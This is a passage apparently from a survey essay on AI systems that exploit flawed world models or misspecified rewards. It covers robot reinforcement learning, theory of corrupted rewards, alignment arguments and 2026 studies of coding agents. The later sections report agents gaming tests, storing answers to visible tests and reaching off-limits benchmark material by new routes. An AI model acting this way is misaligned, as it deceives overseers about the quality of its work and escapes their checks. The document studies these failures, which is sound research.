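In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) attribute many false predictions to training world models on human demonstrations, which mostly show successful attempts. In their system, one model proposes a task based on what is on the table, such as pushing a block or stacking two objects, and a robot policy attempts it. The robot can run overnight without supervision and produces many missed grasps, slips and collisions. They had considered sending the robot wherever the world model was most uncertain, but found this hard to do reliably because the uncertainty estimates shifted as the model was retrained.

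They compared the data by replaying recorded actions in each world model and measuring how much the predicted images differed from the real ones. They measured this difference with LPIPS, where lower scores are better. The last column averages their figures for missed grasps, slides, slips, deformations and collisions.

| Training data | Error on successful attempts | Error on the other five outcomes |
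|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.076 |

With six hours of data, the source of the data hardly affects predictions of success but clearly affects predictions of the other outcomes. The models trained on human data most often erred by predicting success when the robot had failed, which is the kind of error that planners exploit.

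Broad data alone was not enough. When Yin and colleagues used the models to predict how well various policies would do, the model trained on human play did worst and often produced blurred images. They suggest that variety can be harmful when it is unlike anything the policies do. The robot's play data was both broad and relevant, because it came from a policy of the same general kind as those the model had to evaluate.

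For the model trained on robot play, predicted and real success rates across 18 policies had a correlation of 0.88. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to WoVR, reports a correlation of 0.97 over six pairs of task and policy, with 120 simulated and 120 real attempts each. These figures are weaker evidence against exploitation than they look, because a model that overstated every success rate by 20 points would still have a perfect correlation. The 18 policies had also learned from human demonstrations, not inside the world model, so their training gave them no opportunity to exploit its errors.

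Fine-tuning a policy inside a world model is a stronger test. Yin and colleagues started with policies trained on at most ten demonstrations and report that fine-tuning raised real success by up to 65 per cent. The size of this gain is uncertain because they state it once relative to the original policy and once relative to a policy fine-tuned in a world model trained on demonstrations. Fine-tuning in the model trained on demonstrations helped less and became unstable. The policy learned to exploit failures that the model did not detect, and its real success rate fell.

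### A detector of false predictions

A world model can also stay as it is while another model judges its predictions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a detector on recorded actions whose real results they knew. They ran these actions through the world model, measured how far the predicted images departed from the recorded ones, and taught the detector to estimate the discrepancy without seeing the real outcome. During reinforcement learning, the detector gives each predicted clip a score H between 0 and 1, and the reward for the clip becomes:

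R̂ = (1 − αH) × R

Chen and colleagues set α to 0.3 for their main comparison, so a clip with a score of 0.5 keeps 85 per cent of its reward. This works much like an uncertainty penalty, but the estimate comes from past errors rather than from disagreement among models.

In 50 clips that people had labelled, the detector scored the false clip higher than the faithful one in 94 per cent of possible pairs. A standard measure of image quality ranked 31 per cent of the pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp image does not indicate a correct prediction.

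The effect on the policies was smaller. Chen and colleagues compared HaWMPO with their own version of WoVR, which did not collect fresh data. After 200 training steps, the detector had raised the average success rate in LIBERO from 60.9 to 63.7 per cent. The rate rose by 8.0 points on one set of tasks and 2.6 on another, but fell by 2.4 on the third. Raising α to 1 produced a gain of 2.2 points on that third set, but they chose this setting by comparing results on the same tasks.

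On a real G1 robot, the policy trained with the detector succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the initial policy. The three-trial lead over WoVR could easily be due to chance. Success rates also cannot be compared across the two papers. On the second set of tasks, Chen and colleagues' version of WoVR reached 49.6 per cent, while Jiang and colleagues reported 76.2 per cent without fresh data, a difference larger than the effect of either remedy.

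### More accurate world models

Zhou and colleagues tested how much a better world model helps by itself. They kept the initial policy, reward model and training method the same and changed only the environment the policy learned in. The tasks were adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell in RoboTwin, another conventional simulator standing in for the real world. In the table, prediction error is LPIPS for the main camera on held-out recordings, and success is the average over the two tasks from random starting positions.

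| Where the policy trained | Prediction error | Success in RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (initial policy) | – | 71.7% |
| Ctrl-World, a rival video model | 0.318 | 77.5% |
| WoVR's model, adapted to three cameras | 0.231 | 86.9% |
| WoVR+'s model | 0.148 | 92.8% |
| RoboTwin itself, with unlimited attempts | 0 | 96.7% |

As the model's prediction error falls, the policy approaches what it could have learned in the true environment. When Zhou and colleagues trained the policy directly in RoboTwin with a comparable number of attempts, it reached only 74.0 per cent. So when real attempts were limited, an imperfect model was more useful than direct practice.

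The way a policy explores also affects how useful the world model is for training it. Using the same world model, Zhou and colleagues compared random variations that changed from moment to moment with variations that stayed constant over a short series of movements. The changing variations made the robot jitter, which can degrade the model's predictions, and the policy reached 74.2 per cent on the bottle task. With the constant variations, the robot moved more smoothly and the policy reached 91.8 per cent. Part of the gain may have come from wider exploration, since the smoother movements also covered more of the arm's workspace.

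Short rollouts remained useful with these better models. In WoVR, starting some simulated runs just before the point where the policy usually failed raised success from 79.7 to 82.5 per cent. WoVR+ extends this to long tasks by starting separate runs from recorded situations at each stage. Success rose from 30 to 75 per cent on a real four-stage phone-packing task, and by an average of 16.7 percentage points across six real tasks.

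These results concern the world model's accuracy and do not isolate the effect of its size. WoVR used a video model of about 5 billion parameters and WMPO used one of about 1.3 billion, but the two methods also differ in other ways. A larger model could represent more of the world correctly, or it could generate more convincing pictures of things that would not happen, and these comparisons do not show which effect is stronger.

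### Too much search against a fixed model

Even a good model has errors, and a long enough search tends to find them. Yin and colleagues report that prolonged fine-tuning could lower a policy's real success rate while its results in the model kept improving. Small errors in depth or contact had shifted the model's boundary between success and failure, and the policy gradually came to depend on that shift. They recommend stopping early based on real trials, or keeping the policy close to its starting point.

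Chen and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern on one set of tasks. Without the detector, success in LIBERO was 50.4 per cent after 80 training steps, 54.2 after 120 and 49.6 after 200, while with the detector it stayed between 52.2 and 52.8. On the other two sets, success without the detector was still rising at 200 steps, so it does not always decline within that time.

Model exploitation does not always harm real-world performance. In several of Yin and colleagues' runs, policies learned actions that earned high rewards in the model but made no sense in reality, yet these policies often still worked well on the real robot. They attribute this to the robot never encountering the situations in which the policy had learned to exploit the model.

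### When the model cannot represent the truth

Collecting more data helps only if some setting of the model's parameters would fit the data. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk studied Bayesian learning when every available hypothesis is false. As data accumulate, the learner becomes confident in whichever false hypotheses are closest to the truth in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

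An agent's actions also affect which wrong model fits best. Suppose the warehouse robot's model ignores the floor and assumes that breakage equals k times the speed score, where k is the only thing the robot can adjust. The robot scores each plan at speed × (1 − k), so it prefers the fastest plan, C, when k is below 1 and the slowest, A, when k is above 1.

The robot starts with k at zero, takes plan C and incurs breakage of 50, which makes the best-fitting k 2.5. It then keeps to the dry aisle, where nothing breaks. The robot refits k to all its records by least squares, so each safe trip lowers k, which is about 0.9 after seven of them. The robot then takes plan C again, k rises above 1, and the cycle repeats. In the long run it takes plan C about once in seven trips and averages 4.3 per trip instead of 10. More data never ends the cycle, because no single k fits both floors. A model that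 took the floor into account would end it after a few trips.

Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined the resting point of such a process in 2016 and called it a Berk–Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the agent's actions are the best available given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the best available fit to the data those actions produce. In the example this happens at k = 1, where all three plans have a predicted value of zero, so the robot has no reason to prefer any of them.

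Sometimes the model could represent the environment correctly, but the training method favors an incorrect model. Jiang's 2024 note gives an example for a loss associated with MuZero, a game-playing system. This loss replays recorded actions in the model and compares only the predicted rewards with the recorded ones. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. In the first room, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In the second room, the rewards are reversed. The recorded button presses were random.

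The true model picks a room at random and often picks the wrong one, so its squared error averages 1/2. A false model with a single room in which both buttons give a reward of 0.5 has an average squared error of 1/4, so training selects it even with unlimited data. The false model assigns every policy a value of 0.5, although an agent that looks at the room and then presses the correct button earns 1. An agent using the false model would therefore accept a guaranteed reward of 0.7 instead. The correcting loop would not expose this error because the model underestimates the reward the agent could earn.

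### Harm on the first trial

The correcting loop exposes a false prediction only after at least one real failure. That is acceptable when the failure only breaks a load of goods. If plan C destroyed the robot, the data would come too late to help that robot, though its designers could still use them to train others. Chen and colleagues give the risk of damaged hardware as one reason for training policies in world models.

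Yin and colleagues let their robot play unattended only within conservative limits on its joints and workspace. These limits protect the equipment, but they also keep the robot from recording what happens beyond them. The world model then has the least evidence about the actions its designers considered most dangerous. A planner that can simulate those actions can overrate them, with no real trials to correct the error.

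## Does a more capable agent do better or worse with a wrong objective?

A more capable agent with a wrong objective does better by its designers' standards when it finds plans that score well on both the stated and the intended reward, and worse when it finds plans that score well only on the stated one. Searching harder can also make an agent with a false world model do worse, but that agent gets evidence of its mistakes when it acts, whereas an agent with a wrong objective, like the warehouse robot in case 2, does not.

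### Feedback on beliefs and on goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky used this asymmetry in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay arguing that advanced AI is likely to end in disaster. An agent with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and reality, as he puts it, "hits back". Good learners tend to arrive at similar beliefs because they are learning about the same world, but nothing similar leads them to the same goals. An agent can competently pursue any of a vast number of goals. If its goal agrees with the designers' in every case they tested, no failed prediction will reveal that the two differ elsewhere.

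Nate Soares applied the argument to training in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Skills such as planning work in many fields, so a system that acquires them may become competent far outside its training. Soares expects that its good behaviour will not carry over in the same way. He compares this to human evolution, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants. The resulting intelligence also works for spaceflight, but people use it to make contraceptives too.

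The claim about beliefs needs a qualification, because experience corrects only the beliefs that an agent tests. The robot that wrongly expected breakage in the dry aisle never tested that belief. A single trip down the aisle would have corrected it, and the robot would then have earned more of its stated reward. In case 2, the robot has an incentive against correction, because correcting its objective would lower its score on the present one. If its reward counted breakage, the robot would switch from plan B to plan A, and its speed score would fall from 15 to 10.

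### Who supplies the correction?

One reply is that designers can correct an agent's goals, as reality corrects its beliefs. During training, they can give a low reward to any behaviour they can detect and score, which makes that behaviour less likely. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a similar argument in *AI is easy to control* (2023). In case 2, the designers would solve the problem by subtracting breakage from the reward.

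This works only for behaviour that the designers have found. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, by Luo, Luu and colleagues at the company Scale AI (2026), describes a small case. The team repaired a programming task in which an agent had reached material that was supposed to be off limits. The recorded exploit failed when they replayed it, so the repair seemed to work. But they kept watching after the repair and found that, in new runs, one attempt in seven reached the same material by another route.

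Beren Millidge gives a different reply in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Language models also learn from huge amounts of text in which people discuss their values. A model's grasp of human values may therefore extend to situations where it could not yet act effectively.

But an agent can know what people value and still maximise something else. The robot in case 2 correctly predicts the breakage, and it could also predict the designers' annoyance without changing its plan. Millidge's argument is a reason to expect that designers can build a good judge of outcomes. It applies to the agent's own objective only if training makes the agent act on those judgements.

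Yudkowsky and Soares assume that correction will stop too early or cover too little. If people kept scoring the agent's behaviour as its abilities grew, the feedback on its goals would cover the new cases too. The disagreement is therefore partly a practical one about whether people can keep up with scoring the plans a more capable agent finds, and whether anyone will still be able to make corrections after the first bad plan.

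### The value of free information

Greater knowledge always helps an agent by its own standard, at least in expectation. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Let x be what the agent might learn before it chooses an action a. If the information costs nothing and the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, then:

average over x of [max over a of E(R | a, x)] ≥ max over a of E(R | a)

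The left side is the expected reward of an agent that learns x before choosing, and the right side is the expected reward of an agent that chooses without learning x. The informed agent can always ignore x and act as it would have without it, so its expected reward can't be lower. The theorem concerns the average over everything the agent might learn, so a particular piece of information may still mislead it.

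The theorem makes no promise to anyone with a different objective. In case 3, a false belief in a safety cut-off kept a speed-only robot from its most destructive plan. Suppose now that the robot is uncertain and gives a 60 per cent chance to a cut-off that would stop it at full speed, with no goods broken and a score of 0. Plan C then has an expected speed score of 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the robot takes plan B. A free sensor reading that shows whether the cut-off is active changes the result:

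| | Without the reading | With the reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected stated reward (speed) | 15 | 17 | +2 |
| Expected intended value | 4 | −9.6 | −13.6 |

With the reading, the robot switches to plan C whenever there is no cut-off, and the designers lose 34 each time. If the robot had the intended reward, it would take the dry aisle whatever the sensor showed, so the reading would make no difference.

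Information affects the designers only through the choices it changes. In general, their gain or loss is the sum, over every x that changes the agent's choice, of:

probability of x × (intended value of the new choice given x − intended value of the old choice given x)

Here that is 0.4 × (−30 − 4) = −13.6. The sum can also be positive. If the robot learned that somebody had opened a shorter dry route with a speed score of 18, it would switch from plan B to that route, and the intended value would rise from 4 to 18. So when the objective is wrong, knowledge is dangerous only when it leads the agent to plans that its reward overrates.

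### Learning the objective from a faulty signal

Perhaps a capable enough agent could work out for itself that its reward is wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied when this is possible in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, each situation has a true reward between 0 and 1, corresponding to the intended reward U. A corruption function may change that number before the agent observes it. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

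The first theorem shows that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every strategy has a worst case at least half as bad as the worst that any strategy could suffer. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which a true reward of u becomes 1 − u and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other.

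Suppose the robot has 100 hours to divide between the shower and baking cakes. In one world, each hour in the shower is truly worth 1 and baking is worth nothing. In the other, these values are swapped, but the readings are the same. A robot that spends all its time in the shower ends up with either 100 or 0. One that divides its time equally gets 50 in either world, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller shortfall from the maximum of 100. Even perfect knowledge of what causes what would not help, because the two worlds also have the same transitions.

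An agent can fail even when few of its observed rewards are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues assumed that at most a few situations are corrupt, that the agent can reach any situation and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. For example, ten situations might have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with at most two of them corrupt. The situation with an observed reward of 1 may truly be worth 0.1, and the one with an observed reward of 0.1 may be worth 1. An agent that stays where the observed reward is highest then gets 0.9 less reward at every step than it could. A Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true reward can lose just as much, because it has no way to learn which ones are corrupt.

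These are worst cases. An agent that starts with good reason to trust high readings may do well on average, but that reason must come from something other than the readings.

The difficulty arises because the agent learns the reward of a situation only while it is in that situation, so nothing ever contradicts a corrupt reading. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent can do much better if it also receives judgements of situations from elsewhere, for example from a supervisor who evaluates the shower from the living room. They assume that corruption depends only on where the agent is when it receives a judgement, and that at most q places are corrupt. The agent can then learn the true reward in finite time if it can receive a judgement of every situation from more than 2q places, or from one place known to be safe. With two corrupt places, five places give at least three correct judgements,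 which is a majority. The average loss per step then falls to zero in the long run.

This supports both sides of the earlier dispute. Reward data alone cannot correct the objective, as Yudkowsky's argument implies, but judgements from a sufficiently independent source can. The guarantee covers faulty sensors better than faulty judges, because if the supervisor makes the same mistake about the shower from every room, a majority vote repeats it. Everitt and colleagues note that such errors probably need different assumptions.

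### How detailed would a safe objective have to be?

Designers could instead try to specify the objective well enough in advance. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that for a very capable agent this may take an impractical amount of information. Their argument concerns consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. Such an objective can reward an agent for curing cancer even when nobody knows how to do it, whereas an objective that scores actions, for instance by their similarity to human actions, usually can't.

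Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. In the first, an agent acts without any information about the world or the intended reward. In the second, an agent knows the world perfectly but maximises a reward function that contains no information about what the designers want. In their example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies still, while a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce images that score highly. They assume that the second baseline is usually far worse, and call an average intended value catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. Acting in complete ignorance is therefore not catastrophic under this definition, but competently maximising an unrelated reward usually is.

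The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the stated reward R must contain about the intended reward U if the agent is to stay above the threshold v:

I(U; R) ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

I(U; R) is the mutual information, measured in bits. The number w is the average intended value in the second baseline plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has a highest probability with which an agent that knows the world could bring it about. The average of this probability over possible worlds is the outcome's attainability, and p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If p is small, the designers need a long list of acceptable outcomes, because they can't tell in advance which ones will be possible.

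Marklund and colleagues apply this to an agent that maintains the software for a power grid. They suggest that describing one outcome, a whole history of prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. But the factor in square brackets measures the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which may be far less than a full description of one. With v = 0.5 and w = 0.01, this factor is only about 2.3 bits, so if p is one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. Making w a billion times smaller adds only about 15 bits to the factor. The total becomes prohibitive if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or p is far below one in a million. The theorem gives only a lower limit, so 290 kilobytes might not be enough.

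The theorem's more important assumption is that the intended value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, where the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not between groups. For the power grid, they assume that in a given world an agent can bring about either every outcome in a group or none of them, which leaves p as small as before. But a broad group such as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt" contains many histories, and a capable agent could probably reach at least one of them in most worlds. The factor 1/p would then be close to 1. Millidge in effect argues that people's values divide outcomes into broad groups like this one and that models can learn the divisions. The theorem can't be used to determine whether he is right, because it takes the groups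 as given.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can benefit from a poor objective. The agent still knows the world perfectly, but it is penalised for departing from the best policies that need no information. The penalty grows with the KL divergence between its choice and those policies, so it acts as a soft limit on divergence. However few bits the designers can supply, some stated reward and some strength of optimisation make the agent do better than the uninformed baseline, as long as the uninformed policies are not all equally good in reality. The proof doesn't identify the right strength. Designers using Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule face a similar problem, because they have to estimate how far the stated reward differs from the true one.

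The main theorem applies to objectives that designers fix before the agent learns about the world. Marklund and colleagues expect that designers could specify less of the objective at the start if they kept giving feedback, or if the agent asked about outcomes it was unsure of. They leave open whether the danger applies to systems that stop training early and then run with fixed parameters, as many current systems do.

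### Nine wrong rewards

In 2022, Pan and colleagues ran one of the first systematic experiments on how an agent's capability affects the results of training it on a wrong reward. They used four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars on a road, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each faulty reward, they trained policy networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, and measured how well each network did on the intended reward.

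| Task | Fault in the stated reward | Did the intended reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commuting time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No |
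| Epidemic | No political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, gradually |

In four of the five cases where the intended reward fell, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent's behaviour changed. In the epidemic, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the intended reward penalised restricting people when there were few visible signs of infection, treating it as politically damaging.

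Four of the wrong rewards did no harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, the designers wanted points, but the stated reward favoured staying alive and penalised shooting. Larger networks shot less but still earned more points, because they flew better and survived to pass more checkpoints. Some agents instead exploited a bug in the simulator.

The result can depend on which part of capability increases. When the reward put too little weight on smooth movement, a larger network did no harm, but longer training first raised the intended reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the intended reward while the stated reward stayed about the same. These changes all increase search. In the epidemic task, the policymaker instead gained knowledge from more test results, and its intended reward fell slightly, which is the kind of result we would expect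 from the cut-off example.

The insulin result depends on whose objective we treat as the intended one. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, the extra insulin cost more than the avoided hospital visits would have. A patient who cares mainly about safety would prefer the larger networks.

The failures would have been hard to predict from the rewards themselves. In most cases the stated and intended rewards had a strong positive correlation across runs, even when the agent was exploiting the difference. Pan and colleagues also tested several automatic detectors, which compared each policy with a trusted one. Each detector ranked a bad policy above an acceptable one more than 40 per cent of the time on at least one task, where guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time. Designers can penalise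 only the behaviour they notice, and these simple detectors could not reliably identify it.

These policies were small networks trained only on their task, so they had no way to learn that a mayor dislikes unpopular restrictions. Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, which makes them a better test of whether broader knowledge changes the result.

### Coding agents in 2026

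A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. Software tests usually determine whether it has succeeded, so the stated objective is to pass the tests, while the intended one is to produce working software. In these studies, the tests score a task given in the agent's prompt, and may not be the reward it was trained on.

Luo and colleagues used language-model judges to check 3,810 recorded attempts that had passed the tests in five sets of tasks for cases in which the agent had deliberately bypassed the task in a way that affected its grade. The largest changes were in SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are modifications to real software projects. The table compares each company's models on tasks that they all passed, although the newest models passed fewer of them.

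| Company | Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rise fits the view that more capable agents find more exploits. From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5, violations appeared on 25 tasks and disappeared on only one. The trend then reversed with the newest models.

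Part of the drop comes from how Luo and colleagues selected the tasks. If a model stops cheating on a task and then fails it, that result is left out of the comparison. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67 per cent, so selection explains only about 7 points of the drop. Selection explains even less for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol had 71 violations, and GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer tasks than Sol, so Astra must have passed at least 63 of those 71 tasks without a confirmed violation.

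Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because most of the violations that disappeared involved looking up an existing solution. The recorded runs differed in whether the agent could reach one, and the researchers did not change these configurations. On another set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the rate rose from 1.5 per cent for Fable 5 to 3.0 per cent for Fable 5.1, though both rates are too low for the difference to mean much.

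Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found in *SpecBench* that stronger models did better. They set agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. They call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, passed more of the hidden ones and so had smaller gaps.

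A gap between visible and hidden test results can arise without deliberate exploitation. In one database task, a program passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the agent had written separate code for each feature and the parts could not share information. Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare while failures to combine features were much more common, especially in weaker models. Some of the larger gap in weaker models may therefore reflect a lack of skill. But the hidden tests measure what users want more closely than the visible ones do, so stronger models did achieve more of the intended objective while working towards the same imperfect one.

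More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores. When Zhao and colleagues let agents keep revising their programs, the gap grew in later steps in several settings. The gap can grow even while both scores improve, if the visible score rises faster. In one run, though, the search switched to a clearly worse program. An agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search later replaced it with a program that merely stored the answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 per cent of those and none of the hidden ones.

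Better tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap in the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap in the compiler task rose by 25 points. A more accurate stated objective helped where the agent could meet it.

### Capability or changed training?

New models usually differ from old ones in both ability and training, so a trend across releases can't separate the effects of the two. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) suggests that training matters a great deal. It gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as searching log files or speeding up a program, that could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

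Capability on these tasks explains little of that range. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 87.9 per cent of its runs and Opus 4.5 in 88.5 per cent, but o3 used exploits in 11.8 per cent and Opus 4.5 in none. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rates is about 0.26, which is hard to interpret because a run could count as both a success and an exploit.

Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, used exploits in 0.6 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training used reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent, though it was only slightly more successful at the tasks (81.2 per cent compared with 77.8). Their later training differed throughout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It does show that models with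 the same starting point and similar success rates can differ greatly in how often they use exploits.

The environment can affect the exploit rate as much as the model does. When Thaman restricted file access and made the checks stricter, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while success barely changed. This supports Luo and colleagues' caution about their own figures, since a difference in what the agents could access might cause a large fall even if the agents themselves had not changed.

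To isolate the effect of capability, an experiment would have to vary the model's size or knowledge while keeping the later training and the environment fixed. Pan and colleagues did this with small networks. Zhao and colleagues did it for search by giving the same agent more steps, but the stronger and weaker models they compared also differed in training. Thaman instead compared two DeepSeek models that had the same starting point but different later training. None of the three coding studies includes a controlled test of the effect of greater knowledge.

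Thaman's results on harder tasks suggest one reason why the effect of capability may be hard to determine. All 13 models used exploits more often on these tasks, which required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from 0 to 1.2 per cent for Opus 4.5, although the increase for Opus 4.5 is so small that it could be due to chance. If the difficulty of honest work causes exploitation, a more capable agent should cheat less on any given task, because it finds the honest solution easier. But people also give more capable agents harder tasks, where the honest solution may again be difficult and the tests are more likely to miss something.

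## Is an error in a learned reward model a false belief or a wrong objective?

An error in a learned reward model can be a false belief or a wrong objective, depending on how the agent uses the model. The agent may care about something outside the model, such as its designers' approval, and use the model to estimate it. The error is then a false belief that evidence can correct. If the agent instead maximises the model's output, the error is a wrong objective, and learning what the designers approve of gives the agent no reason to change its plan.

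### Two robots with the same reward model

Suppose the warehouse designers stop writing the robot's reward by hand and instead rate some past trips and train a reward model to predict their ratings. All those trips were on dry floors, so the model overrates plan B, the walking-pace shortcut across the wet floor. It gives plan B a score of 15, although the designers would rate it 4. It correctly gives the dry aisle 10.

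A robot that maximises the reward model's output crosses the wet floor. It keeps doing so even after learning that the designers rated the trip 4, because the model's output is still 15. A robot that maximises the rating it expects from the designers also crosses the wet floor on its first trip, since the reward model is its best evidence. But once it sees the rating of 4, it switches to the dry aisle. Asking the designers beforehand would also help the second robot but not the first.

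In the five-part division of the loss, the error of 11 counts as misspecification (term 5) for the robot that maximises the model's output, and as the gap between predicted and realised value (term 4) for the robot that maximises the rating.

Developers of language models face the same distinction in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the usual procedure. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give each response a score r so that:

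P(response 2 beats response 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₂ − r₁))

A response that scores 1 higher than another should therefore win 73 per cent of comparisons. The developers then train the language model (the policy) to produce high-scoring responses. While the reward model stays fixed, its errors act as a wrong objective for the policy, but they are false beliefs for the developers, who wanted to predict people's preferences. The developers can collect more comparisons and retrain the reward model, but nothing in the policy's objective leads it to seek that correction.

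### Treating the stated reward as evidence

An agent can treat even a handwritten reward as evidence about what its designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that designers write a reward with particular training environments in mind. Their agent assumes that the stated reward R probably produces good behaviour in those environments, but not necessarily anywhere else:

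P(R | U, training environment) ∝ exp(β × value under U of the behaviour that R produces there)

Here U is the intended reward and β measures how well the designer chooses rewards. The agent starts with a prior over possible intended rewards and updates it by Bayes' rule.

In case 2, the robot correctly predicts the breakage, but its reward counts only speed. Suppose the designers tested that reward only on dry floors, where no plan breaks anything. "Speed" and "speed minus breakage" then give every tested plan the same value, so the stated reward doesn't favor either one as the intended objective. If the robot's prior probability that breakage matters is p, plan B has an expected value of 15 − 11p. The robot chooses the dry aisle, worth 10, if p is above 5/11, the same threshold as for a reward that underweights breakage.

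Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their agent more cautious than this. It samples possible intended rewards and judges plans by the least favourable reward in the sample. Plan B then scores 4 even if p is small, as long as the sample includes a reward that counts breakage.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world in which a robot has to reach a target. The designer's reward favours dirt over grass and does not account for lava, because the training map contains none. An agent that took this reward literally could drive through lava on the test maps, while the cautious agent reliably avoided lava when it could identify each type of terrain. Both agents did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could misclassify lava as the target. A drawback of the cautious agent is that it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect that asking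 the designer follow-up questions will be important.

The method depends on the prior. If the warehouse robot gives zero probability to every reward that counts breakage, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero, however many complaints the robot receives. Its error is a false belief, but no evidence can correct it, so the robot keeps crossing the wet floor just as it would with a wrong objective. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward need not be one the designer could have written down, but the agent still needs a prior over true rewards. A prior can leave out the true reward by accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an agent that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of features. They point out that if the features were the red, green and blue values of the terrain, probably no weighted sum would represent the true reward well.

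The agent can also misunderstand how its designers make mistakes. The formula treats their errors as random, not systematic. Suppose the designers did test the robot on a wet floor but looked only at closed cartons, so they never noticed the breakage. The robot would infer that they probably don't mind breakage, because they saw the wet floor and still left breakage out of the reward. More tests of this kind would make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

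### Two gaps between the reward model and what people want

The closed cartons illustrate a problem that more labels cannot solve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish the mismatch between a reward model and its labels from the mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Let L be the score that a plan would get from the raters' own judgements. The total error is then:

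R − U = (R − L) + (L − U)

R − L is the gap between the model and the label, and L − U is the gap between the label and the intent. Suppose the raters judge the warehouse trips from photographs and notice only 4 of the 11 points of breakage on the wet floor.

| Source of the score | Dry aisle | Wet floor, walking pace | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
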